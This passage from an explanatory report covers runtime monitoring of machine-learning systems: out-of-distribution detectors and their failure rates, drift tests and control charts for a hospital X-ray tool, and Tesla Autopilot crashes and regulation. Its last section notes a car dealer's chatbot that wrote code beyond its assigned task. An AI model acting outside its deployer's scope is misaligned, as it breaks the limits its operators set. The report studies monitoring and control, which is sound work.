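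Engineers can verify and certify the written rules more easily than the other two kinds, because those learn their limits from data. Many published out-of-distribution detectors use a model's internal values, so Dario and colleagues would move them to the last row. When such a detector raises an alarm, engineers cannot tell whether the input was unusual or the model processed an ordinary one incorrectly.

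Dario and colleagues tried three checks on a model that finds the runway in simulated images from a landing aircraft. Their rules limited the aircraft's position and angles, for example requiring it to be within 3 nautical miles of the runway and rolled by no more than 10 degrees. The input monitor measured four simple image properties, including brightness and saturation, and rejected images with extreme values. The model-scope monitor recorded the ranges of the model's internal values for correct detections in training, and rejected detections whose values fell outside those ranges.

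The model made an error on about 20% of the 2,212 test images. The table scales the results to 1,000 images. Its last column gives the expected number of errors caught by rejecting the same number of images at random.

| Monitors in use | Errors caught | Errors left | Correct results rejected | Errors caught by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 0 |
| Design-domain rules | 46 | 156 | 159 | 41 |
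| Input monitor | 41 | 161 | 150 | 39 |
| Model-scope monitor | 40 | 162 | 66 | 21 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 82 |

Together, the monitors cut errors from 20% of all images to 10.5%, but they rejected 41% of all images, and the model was still wrong on nearly 18% of those that passed. The model-scope monitor caught about twice as many errors as random rejection would have, while the rules and the input monitor caught few more than random rejection.

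This comparison is slightly biased against the rules, because they are meant to reject images for which the provider makes no promise, even if the model is right about them. Dario and colleagues still consider the loss of correct results too high for safety-critical use.

The input monitor was much more useful on deliberately degraded images. With the heaviest noise, the model failed on 82% of images. The input monitor rejected all of them, while the model-scope monitor caught only about one error in 17. But with moderate frosted blur, the input monitor caught only about one error in six. The rules could not help with any of these images because degrading them did not change the aircraft's position or angles.

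### Checking driving conditions with a vision-language model

The runway system's written conditions also excluded fog and rain, but its monitor could not check for them because the data contained no weather records. Many written conditions have no matching sensor. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models, which can answer questions about images, could recognise such conditions without special training.

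The researchers collected ten photographs for each of 232 driving conditions, including road markings, signs and weather. When they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a plain list of the conditions, it recognised the right one in 40% of the photographs. Splitting the task among five specialised prompts with step-by-step instructions raised this to 73%, but used about 18 times as much prompt text. Asking the model to recheck its answers reduced the figure to 36%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached 73% with the best prompts.

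Each photograph had only one label, so this test measured missed conditions but not false alarms. On a second collection, with fewer, more common types of object, GPT-4o found 92% of the objects, and 82% of its detections were correct. Gemini found 98%, but only 71% of its detections were correct.

Ünal and colleagues conclude that a recall of 73% is too low for a model to monitor conditions alone in a car, because the driving system could switch on where it should not. They think the models could help people check routes in advance. They warn that a false alarm can trigger an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre, which is dangerous in dense traffic. Current models are much stronger than the ones they tested and may miss less, but a car maker would still have to measure false alarms on rare conditions.

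### How a detector judges a single input

For many inputs, nobody has a rule or a sensor reading to check. A detector then has to judge from the input and the model, usually in three steps:

1. It calculates a score for how normal the input looks.
2. It compares the score with a threshold, which engineers set in advance on normal inputs, often so that 95% of them pass.
3. It accepts the input or raises an alarm.

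The simplest score is the model's confidence, the highest probability it assigns to any class. A detector may also use reconstruction error. Engineers train a second network to compress and rebuild normal images, and an image it rebuilds badly is probably unlike those it was trained on. This method works less well for images near the edge of the normal range.

Another common score is the distance from the training data. Instead of comparing pixels, the detector compares features, which are the numbers a network calculates on the way to its answer. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, give the formula for the Mahalanobis distance:

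d(x, c) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

Here φ(x) is the list of features for input x, μ_c is the average list for class c, and Σ is a matrix that describes how the features vary individually and together. The detector calculates d for every class and raises an alarm if even the smallest value is large.

Dividing by the usual variation gives more weight to differences in features that normally vary little. Suppose an image differs from the nearest class average by 2 on each of two unrelated features. A feature that normally varies by 0.5 adds (2 / 0.5)² = 16 to the distance, while one that normally varies by 4 adds only (2 / 4)² = 0.25, for a total of 16.25. If both features follow a bell curve, 95% of normal images have a distance below about 6, so an alarm set at that level would flag this image.

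### What the benchmarks show

Krumpl and colleagues compared 23 detectors, including their own, PRISM, on everyday photographs, medical images and industrial inspection images. They report the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random normal image as more normal than a random image from outside the normal data.

| Detector | Everyday | Medical | Industrial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
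| Mahalanobis distance | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Mahalanobis distances from several layers, tuned on outside examples | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| PRISM | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The two simplest detectors work equally well on everyday photographs, but one of them, model confidence, is little better than chance on medical images. On images from keyhole surgery, another confidence-based score had an AUC of 0.33, meaning it usually rated outside images as more normal than genuine surgery images. A hospital therefore cannot rely on a detector just because it works well on everyday photographs.

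The tuned detector did best on medical images but fell to 0.54 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its tuning depended on which outside examples the researchers chose. PRISM, which needs no outside examples, combines features from early, middle and late layers of the network and measures how much of an image's features the usual patterns don't explain. With a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, it still accepted about 21% of the outside medical images.

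Results also depend heavily on which outside images a benchmark contains. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested one strong classifier on 14 existing test sets, using the best of 21 detectors for each. With the usual threshold, the share of outside images that got past the detector ranged from 1.2% for a set of plants to 48.2% for the hardest set.

They then built a harder test from ImageNet's labelling mistakes. It contains 655 images that belong to none of the 1,000 classes but had once been labelled as if they did, such as a Denison barb (a freshwater fish) labelled as an electric ray. Every combination of model and detector that could work in practice accepted at least 51% of these images.

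One vision-language model accepted only 6% when the researchers gave it the names of the correct outside classes. The model could tell the fish apart when it had the right names, but an ordinary user would not know which names to supply. For the X-ray tool, a holiday photograph would be easy to detect, but an adolescent's chest X-ray would be harder, as the fish were.

### The objection that detectors measure the wrong thing

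Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that these failures have a deeper cause than badly chosen scores. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns the features that separate cats from dogs. If an aeroplane shares some of the features that mark a dog, the classifier may label it a dog with high confidence.

A model's confidence measures how strongly it favors one known label over the others, not whether any of them fits. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues found that confidence-based scores accepted over 60% of outside images on average. Confidence was also low for many genuine ImageNet photographs that showed several objects, because more than one label was correct. The scores separated these photographs from outside images with an AUC of only about 0.6.

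Distance measures have a related problem, because the network may never have learned the features that distinguish new inputs from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a model on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUC of 0.54, barely above chance. The training had not required the model to learn how cats differ from dogs. By the same reasoning, training the X-ray tool to separate urgent from non-urgent cases in adults does not require it to learn how a child's chest differs from an adult's.

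Several common remedies leave the problem in place:

- **Larger models** learn more features, but slowly. Even with one very large model, a simple classifier that had seen both normal and outside examples could not fully separate them.
- **Ensembles** raise an alarm when several models disagree. With enough training data, the models increasingly agree, even about strange inputs.
- **An extra "anything else" class** works if the outside examples in training resemble those that arrive later. A model trained with cups and skyscrapers as its outside examples recognised bottles and cans as outside, but not hamsters or mice.

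A detector that models the normal data and rejects whatever is improbable still needs information about what outside readings look like. Suppose normal readings centre on 0 and outside readings on 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. Under an accurate model of the normal readings, −2 and 2 are equally improbable, so the detector would reject both or neither. But 2 is about seven times more likely to be an outside reading than a normal one, while −2 is about 400 times more likely to be normal.

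The objection is strong against detectors that use only a classifier's confidence or its last layer of features. It is weaker against PRISM, which uses early layers that keep details the final layers discard, and PRISM's medical results suggest that this helps. But Rozumnyi and colleagues' near misses show that knowing what to look for is still a large advantage. Where a provider can name an unsuitable group, it should write a rule to check for that group, such as a date-of-birth check for children, instead of relying on a general detector.

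Li and colleagues also advise developers to decide whether a system should detect a change or work despite it. If a new scanner produces slightly darker images of the same anatomy, the hospital would rather have a tool that ranks them correctly than one that rejects them. Training a model to reject outside images can make it worse at handling such changes. In one of their experiments, training a model to give uncertain predictions on outside images reduced its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by over 10%.

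### Why most alarms can be false

As with flags for a rare disease, most of a good detector's alarms are false if out-of-context inputs are rare. Suppose 1% of the images sent to the X-ray tool are out of context, and a detector catches 95% of them while raising a false alarm on 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 images:

- 100 are out of context, and the detector catches 95.
- 9,900 are in context, and the detector raises a false alarm on 495.

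Only 95 of the 590 alarms are correct, or about 16%. The result depends strongly on how common the problem is:

| Share of images out of context | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |

The 5% false-alarm rate is realistic because detectors are usually set to let 95% of normal inputs pass. Catching 95% of out-of-context images is optimistic. At PRISM's average for medical images, the detector would catch 79 of the 100, and about 14% of its alarms would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct when 1% of images are out of context, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1% with no loss of detection.

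Rules that remove unsuitable images before the detector runs reduce the share of its alarms that are correct. If checks on age and machine type remove 80 of the 100 unsuitable images, the detector catches 19 of the remaining 20 and still raises 495 false alarms, so fewer than 4% of its alarms are correct. The rules make the hospital safer, but they also give staff more reason to ignore the detector. The provider should therefore choose the detector's threshold using the images that the rules let through.

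### Noticing a gradual change

A detector that checks one image at a time can miss a gradual change, such as a rise in the share of elderly patients. To find such a change, a monitor can compare recent images with images from a period when the hospital had confirmed that the tool worked.

A two-sample test estimates how often two samples from the same source would differ as much as these do. Badea and colleagues used a version that works as follows:

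1. Take 200 reference images and 200 recent ones, and turn each into a short list of numbers from the model's internal features or its outputs.
2. Transform the numbers so that a change in their spread also moves their average, then measure the squared distance between the two groups' averages.
3. Shuffle the 400 images into two random groups of 200 and measure the distance again. Do this 999 times.
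4. Count the shuffles, b, that give a distance at least as large as the original. The p-value is (1 + b) / 1,000.

If nine shuffles match or exceed the original distance, the p-value is 0.01, so chance alone would rarely produce such a difference.

Badea and colleagues altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or rotating them, and ran the test with two classifiers. The test raised an alarm in 97% of cases when applied to internal features and in 52% when applied to outputs. However, the change in the average predicted probability, which is computed from the outputs, was the best predictor of how much the classifiers' probabilities would worsen. Neither signal from the internal features beat a simple guess based on the average damage from other alterations.

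When the outcome was how well the classifiers ranked patients, however, a signal from the internal features predicted the damage best. The alterations were artificial and both classifiers fell below the study's minimum standard, so the exact figures may not apply in a hospital. The results still support treating an alarm from internal features as a reason to investigate rather than as evidence that patients are receiving worse care.

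The size of the window also affects how reliably and how quickly a change can be detected. Suppose the X-ray tool used to flag 10% of images and now flags 15%. With 200 images in each window, the difference is only about 1.5 times its standard error, which could easily be chance. With 2,000 in each, it is nearly five times the standard error, but at 1,000 images a week, the larger window takes two weeks to fill. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, which examined chest X-rays from the period when COVID-19 emerged, also found that detection depends heavily on sample size.

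Frequent testing produces false alarms. If the hospital tests eight properties every week at the 5% level, it should expect about 21 false alarms a year even if nothing changes.

### Adding up evidence with control charts

Factories have long used control charts, which track a running statistic and raise an alarm when it leaves its normal range. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends them for hospitals because a well-designed chart limits the rate of false alarms while still detecting real changes quickly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) combines control charts with out-of-distribution detection for radiology images.

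In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) ran two commercial products on past chest X-rays from two National Health Service (NHS) trusts in Britain. For each finding, they estimated how likely a positive result was given the patient's age and sex. They then set up charts that add up evidence image by image to detect a doubling or halving of the odds of a positive result.

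For a doubling of the odds, each flag adds ln(2 / (1 + p)) to the total and each image without a flag subtracts ln(1 + p), where p is the expected chance of a flag. In a common version, the total never falls below zero. If the X-ray tool should flag 10% of images, each flag adds about 0.60 and each other image subtracts about 0.10, so the total tends to stay low. If the odds double, the tool flags about 18% of images, and the total rises by about 0.03 per image on average. With an alarm limit of 6, the alarm would come after about 200 images. A lower limit would give a faster alarm but more false ones.

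Luis and colleagues set the limits on their charts by simulation, so that each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing had changed. A hospital that ran 20 such charts should expect about one false alarm. The researchers found few changes in the products' outputs, and most of the unusual images had quality problems that staff could correct. These results come from only one of the two trusts, because the platform kept its raw monitoring data for 30 days and the researchers extracted the other trust's data too late.

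The study shows that such monitoring is feasible, but not that it prevents harm. The researchers processed old images and did not aim to measure whether the products' findings were correct.

### Changes that leave the inputs looking the same

None of these comparisons can detect a concept shift, in which only the right answers change, as when the hospitals start to count smaller lung nodules as urgent. Suppose 200 of every 10,000 images were urgent under the old criteria, and the X-ray tool flagged 180 of them. The new criteria add 100 urgent images, but the tool flags only ten of these because it still treats them like non-urgent images.

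Under the new criteria, the tool catches 190 of 300 urgent images, so its sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 63%. It receives the same images, gives them the same scores and still flags 1,160 of them, so monitoring only its inputs and outputs cannot reveal the drop. Someone has to tell the provider about the new criteria or compare the tool's flags with new decisions by radiologists.

Correct answers, or labels, would reveal the problem but often arrive late. *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* points out that most uses of control charts assume the true result is available soon after the prediction, which is not the case in breast screening. It proposes comparing the distribution of the AI's results with a well-understood reference distribution instead. This can be done sooner, but it misses the problem if the outputs don't change.

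The delay can be long even if only lung cancer counts as urgent. Suppose the hospital group sees about 30 patients with lung cancer a month, and the tool's sensitivity drops from 90% to 75%. The group would expect about seven or eight misses a month instead of three. If it raised an alarm at seven or more misses, it would have about a 65% chance of detecting the drop in the first month's data, with a false alarm in about 3% of normal months. But in the English trial of X-ray prioritisation, the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with the software. Even if the first month's data triggered the alarm, the group would learn of the problem more than two months after it began.

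A hospital must also keep its monitoring data until the labels arrive. With a 30-day retention limit like the one in Luis and colleagues' study, it would delete the records of most lung cancer patients before their diagnoses were known.

Staff agreement with the system is one possible substitute for labels that arrive late. Luis and colleagues asked four readers at each trust to accept or reject AI results in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed stable at one trust and rose at the other. The researchers suspect growing automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. But the readers may also have learned when the products were reliable, and agreement alone cannot distinguish the two. Radiologists at the hospital group could avoid this problem by reading a small random sample of images without seeing the tool's flags, though this would add some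 work each week.

### What should follow an alarm

The right response to an alarm depends on how much harm a false alarm causes compared with a missed one. In the 1% example, the detector raises about 5.2 false alarms for each correct one, so acting on every alarm is worthwhile only if responding to a correct alarm prevents more than 5.2 times as much harm as an unnecessary response causes.

The hospital could defer to a person by asking a radiographer to look at each image that triggers an alarm. At one minute per flagged image, this would take about ten hours for every 10,000 images processed, including more than eight hours on false alarms. That amount of time may be acceptable, but a radiographer who finds that five in six alarms are false may stop looking carefully.

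Reducing what the system does is often less disruptive. The X-ray tool could leave an image that seems outside its intended conditions in its normal place in the queue and mark it "not ranked". If 200 of 10,000 images are urgent and the tool would normally move 180 of them up, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean that about nine of those 180 lose their priority. A radiologist would still read all nine. Since the tool's safety already depends on that reading, this is a sensible default for single images.

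If an alarm concerns a whole month's data, the hospital could stop using the tool until someone finds the cause. This would probably do little harm, since prioritisation did not significantly shorten the time to diagnosis in the English trial. Stopping is much harder for a car in dense traffic or an aircraft close to the runway. Such systems need more accurate monitors because they have no low-risk way to respond to a false alarm.

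Retraining is the slowest response and can be the wrong one. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* advises hospitals to find the root cause before choosing a correction. If staff are taking blurred images, the hospital should fix the imaging, because a model retrained on those images may learn to accept poor quality. If the criteria for urgency have changed, the tool needs new labels and probably new training.

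A retrained model also needs new tests. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, if operating conditions change, developers may have to retrain the detector as well as the model, and update the written conditions and the safety argument. For the X-ray tool, the provider would also have to set new thresholds and collect new reference images. This could take months, so the hospital would need to decide whether to restrict the tool or switch it off in the meantime.

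## Driver assistance used outside its intended roads

The X-ray tool can leave an image outside its intended conditions unranked for a radiologist to read, but a car travelling at 69 mph can only fall back on its driver. Tesla's Autopilot relies on that driver both to choose suitable roads and to keep watching the road.

Autopilot combines traffic-aware cruise control, which sets the speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Engineers call this Level 2 automation because it steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person must supervise it constantly.

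### The manual and the software

Tesla's owner's manual listed the conditions Autopilot was designed for, which amount to an operational design domain. *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) on a fatal crash in 2019, compared those conditions with Autopilot's software.

| Condition in the manual | What the software did in 2019 |
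|---|---|
| Limited-access highways with no cross traffic | Also worked on roads with junctions and driveways |
| No city streets | Did not restrict use by class of road |
| Clear lane markings | Needed adequate lane markings |
| Hands on the wheel at all times | Warned the driver after a delay |

The software enforced only one of the road conditions in the table, the lane markings. A driver who had never read the manual could switch on Autopilot on an ordinary main road and reasonably conclude that it was meant to be used there.

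The check on the driver's attention was also loose. The car showed a warning if a sensor detected no turning force on the steering wheel for 60 seconds at 25 mph, about 25 seconds at 69 mph, or 10 seconds at 90 mph. At 69 mph, the car would travel nearly half a mile in that time. Force on the wheel is also a poor measure of attention, since a driver can rest a hand there while reading a phone.

### The crash at Delray Beach

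At 6:17 on the morning of 1 March 2019, a 50-year-old man was driving his Tesla Model 3 to work on US Highway 441 in Delray Beach, Florida, a route he took every day. The highway had two lanes in each direction and a speed limit of 55 mph, and 34 roads and driveways joined it along the five miles around the crash site.

The driver set the cruise control to 69 mph about 12 seconds before the crash and turned on Autosteer about 2 seconds later. For the last 7.7 seconds, the car detected no force on the steering wheel. A lorry pulled out of a farm entrance without coming to a full stop and began to cross less than 4 seconds before the impact, when the Tesla was at most about 400 feet away.

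Neither the driver nor the car braked. The Tesla went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died. The hands-off warning would have come about 17 seconds after the impact. Tesla told the investigators that it had not designed the car's collision warning and emergency braking to respond to crossing traffic.

The NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, which it blamed on overreliance on automation. It also listed Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to its intended conditions as a contributing cause. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to take evasive action. This hazard would not have arisen on a road without junctions.

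### What the NTSB recommended

The board had investigated a similar crash in May 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing its path near Williston, Florida. Fortune (2017) reported that the investigators found Autopilot had worked as designed, but that the design let drivers go for long periods without steering or watching the road.

After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers limit their systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to sense whether the driver was engaged. It also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, to develop a method for verifying such limits. The NTSB cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations.

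The NTSB rated the other five manufacturers' responses acceptable. Tesla did not formally respond, although it made the hands-off warnings more frequent and added a lockout for drivers who triggered too many. During a later investigation, Tesla told the board that design-domain limits did not apply to Level 2 systems because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It argued that Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver remained attentive and ready to take over.

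This reply is consistent with the manual only if the conditions listed there were only advice. It also assumes an attentive driver, and the driver at Williston was not attentive. NHTSA answered that it had no plans for a verification method and would act if it saw a pattern of defects.

### NHTSA's review of 956 crashes

In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation into eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas using Autosteer. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It studied 446 in detail, using video, event recorders and data logs. For the other 510 it relied mainly on Tesla's own accounts, with video and logs for some. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts the crashes as follows.

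| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off Autosteer, apparently by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Autopilot was unrelated or not fully engaged | 81 | 7 |
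| Cause was unclear | 131 | 4 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

The frontal crashes are the most informative about drivers' attention. For 109 of them, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to a driver who was watching. This was at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 with at least ten seconds. In 82% of the 135 incidents where logs recorded the driver's reaction, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

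All these drivers had satisfied Autopilot's checks on engagement. NHTSA concluded that foreseeable misuse had played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes, and described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Compared with other manufacturers, Tesla had paired a weak check on the driver with a system that would run almost anywhere. When the driver steered manually, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off, whereas the competing systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control.

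The review covers only crashes, so it leaves out drivers who saw a hazard and braked in time. The 82% figure therefore describes how these crashes happened and does not measure how often people using Autopilot stop paying attention.

The review also does not give a crash rate. Tesla mostly received data from crashes severe enough to deploy an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deployed in only 18% of the crashes that US police recorded in 2021. Tesla's published safety figures typically count such deployments per mile, so they leave out most collisions.

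### The recall and the inquiry into it

Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars on 12 December 2023. It stated in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) that it had designed basic Autosteer for controlled-access highways, and that the feature's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". It also said that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was acting to resolve the investigation.

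The remedy was a software update that made warnings more prominent and simplified switching Autosteer on and off. It also added checks when drivers used Autosteer outside controlled-access highways or approached traffic lights and stop signs, and it suspended Autosteer use for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update addressed the second of the NTSB's two requests but left the first largely unmet, because it did not block Autosteer on unsuitable roads.

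NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's recall on the same day it closed the original investigation. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites concerns about 20 crashes in cars that had received the update and about the agency's own preliminary tests. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part. NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had left related updates out of the recall.

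Tesla had installed the update in 98.8% of the recalled cars by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure does not show whether the update worked. The 20 crashes do not show this either, because nobody has published an estimate of how many would have occurred without the update. NHTSA appears not to have published a conclusion to the inquiry.

### Full Self-Driving and poor visibility

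Tesla's newer software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is also a Level 2 system, but Tesla offers it for city streets as well as highways. Road type is therefore less of a limit on its use, and conditions such as glare and fog matter more because the system detects its surroundings only with cameras.

Tesla's cars have a runtime monitor that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view has degraded and warn the driver. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its investigation of that monitor after identifying nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in some of these crashes the software also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

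Tesla began work on a better monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from seven months earlier. Tesla concluded that the new version might have affected three of the nine crashes. The investigation now covers 3.2 million vehicles and has reached the stage required before the agency can demand a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

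In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into failures on roads the software is meant to handle, so restricting it to those roads would not prevent them. The investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers about 2.88 million vehicles and includes reports of cars driving through red lights.

In April 2026, NHTSA closed a case about a feature that lets owners move a parked car a short distance with a phone app. According to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026), the regulator had reports of about 100 crashes but no injuries. The cars were moving too slowly for the feature's mistakes to do much harm.

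*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counted 236 crashes in July 2026 in which Tesla's driver assistance was reportedly in use, four of them fatal. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three further fatal cases from partly redacted federal records. The monthly count could be rising because the software is getting worse or because people are driving more miles with it, and the totals alone do not show which.

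### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, eight weeks after the Delray Beach crash, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was severely injured.

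Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla, arguing that the company had designed Autopilot for highways but let it run on a road that ended at a stop sign, and did too little to check whether the driver was watching. Their lawyer also told the jury that the name "Autopilot" showed a willingness to mislead people, according to Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*.

Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. He had taken his eyes off the road to search for a phone, and he was pressing the accelerator, which overrides the cruise control. This is a serious argument, because a driver pressing the accelerator is not simply leaving the car to drive itself. The plaintiffs replied that he would not have looked away for so long if he had not trusted the system to stop the car.

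In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

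Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August 2026. In July several groups had filed briefs on Tesla's side:

- The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and its allies object that the verdict would create a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry.
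- The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Applied to Tesla's share, that limit would cut the punitive award to about $128 million.

The Chamber's objection applies to technical limits, because a duty to include any safeguard a competitor has invented would keep changing, and manufacturers could not know in advance whether a design was lawful. But Tesla had already listed the kinds of roads it designed Autopilot for, and in September 2017, about 19 months before McGee's crash, the NTSB asked it to limit Autopilot to them. Requiring a company to enforce its own stated conditions is a narrower duty than requiring it to match its competitors' safeguards.

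### Limiting a feature to mapped roads

General Motors took the other approach with Super Cruise, which it introduced in 2017. The car compares its position with a detailed map and engages the feature only on roads that the company has approved. A camera also checks that the driver is looking ahead. The original map contained only limited-access highways, so Super Cruise would not have engaged at the farm entrance in Delray Beach or the T-junction in Key Largo. General Motors has since added some undivided roads, so how strict the limit is depends on which roads the company includes in the map.

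The technology is therefore practical, but there is little evidence that it reduces crashes. No published study appears to have isolated the effect of a road limit, and three obstacles make that effect hard to estimate from existing figures.

**Highways are safer per mile.** Suppose that any car, with or without assistance, crashes once every 4 million miles on limited-access highways and once every million miles elsewhere. One brand's customers drive half their assisted miles on highways and half elsewhere, so they have five crashes in 8 million miles. Another brand allows its feature only on highways, so its customers have two crashes in the same distance. The second feature looks two and a half times as safe, although neither prevents any crashes.

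Super Cruise uses a map to limit where it works and a camera to check that the driver is paying attention. If its users crash less often, the cause could be the limit on roads, the better attention check, or the kind of people who buy the cars.

**Many crashes happen on suitable roads.** The NTSB's 2020 review of Autopilot drew on four crashes. Those at Williston and Delray Beach involved crossing lorries, but the other two, at Culver City and Mountain View in California, happened on freeways. In early 2024, drivers using Ford's BlueCruise, which is limited to mapped highways, hit stationary cars on interstates in Texas and Pennsylvania, killing three people.

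NHTSA's figures also suggest an upper bound on how many crashes a limit on road type could prevent. Such a limit would do little for the 145 cars that lost grip, unless it also covered the weather. Some of the 211 frontal crashes happened on roads with cross traffic, including a fatal collision with a turning lorry in Virginia in July 2023. But the regulator did not publish a breakdown by road type, so nobody can tell from its review how many of them a map-based limit would have prevented.

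A better test would compare the same cars before and after an update that restricts the feature to certain roads. It would count every crash, including those that happen when people drive the excluded roads by hand, because the restriction saves lives only if people drive more safely on those roads without the feature. That seems likely where there is crossing traffic that an inattentive driver would miss, but a tired driver who drifts out of the lane on an empty rural road could be safer with the feature on.

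### The case for leaving the choice to the driver

That possibility is one of the better arguments for Tesla's position. Another is that the class of a road only roughly indicates how dangerous it is. A driver can see that a divided road with one junction is quiet and dry, or that an approved highway is covered in fog. A map may be out of date, and it doesn't show an accident around the next bend.

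Limits also mean that the feature has to hand back control when the car reaches them. In the 111 crashes in which drivers apparently switched off Autosteer unintentionally, lane-keeping stopped but cruise control stayed on. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the driver overriding Autosteer. A feature that switched itself off at the edge of a map could cause similar confusion unless it gave a clear warning well in advance.

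But people are much better at choosing a road than at watching it for an hour. The NTSB, citing its own investigations and other research, reports that people are poor at monitoring automation. The man who died at Delray Beach knew the road well, and his wife described him as vigilant when she had ridden with him on Autopilot. Experience can make the problem worse, since each uneventful trip gives the driver a reason to relax. And people outside the car, like Benavides and Angulo, have not agreed to rely on the driver's judgement.

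The argument for driver choice is therefore stronger when the car can confirm that the driver is looking at the road than when it detects only a hand on the wheel. A manufacturer could also vary the rules by road, allowing free use on mapped highways, requiring a lower top speed and a stricter camera check on other main roads, and blocking use where stop signs or crossing traffic are common. The extra checks in Tesla's recall were a step towards such a scheme, but they still let the driver continue using the system.

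## Keeping assistants and agents to their assigned tasks

No company can list every request that people will type into its chatbot, whereas General Motors can list the roads on which its driver assistance may run. A chatbot's language model can usually write a poem or software as readily as it can answer a customer's question. A deployer that wants only a booking assistant has to restrict the model to that task and check that it keeps to it.

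An out-of-domain request falls outside the tasks that the deployer assigned, but it may otherwise look ordinary. For example, a hospital's booking assistant should decline a clearly written question about income tax, even if a statistical out-of-distribution detector does not flag it.

### Off-topic answers, wrong answers and unauthorised actions

In December 2023, visitors to a California car dealer's website discovered that its sales chatbot would also write computer code. This was outside its scope, since the dealer had installed it to answer questions about cars.

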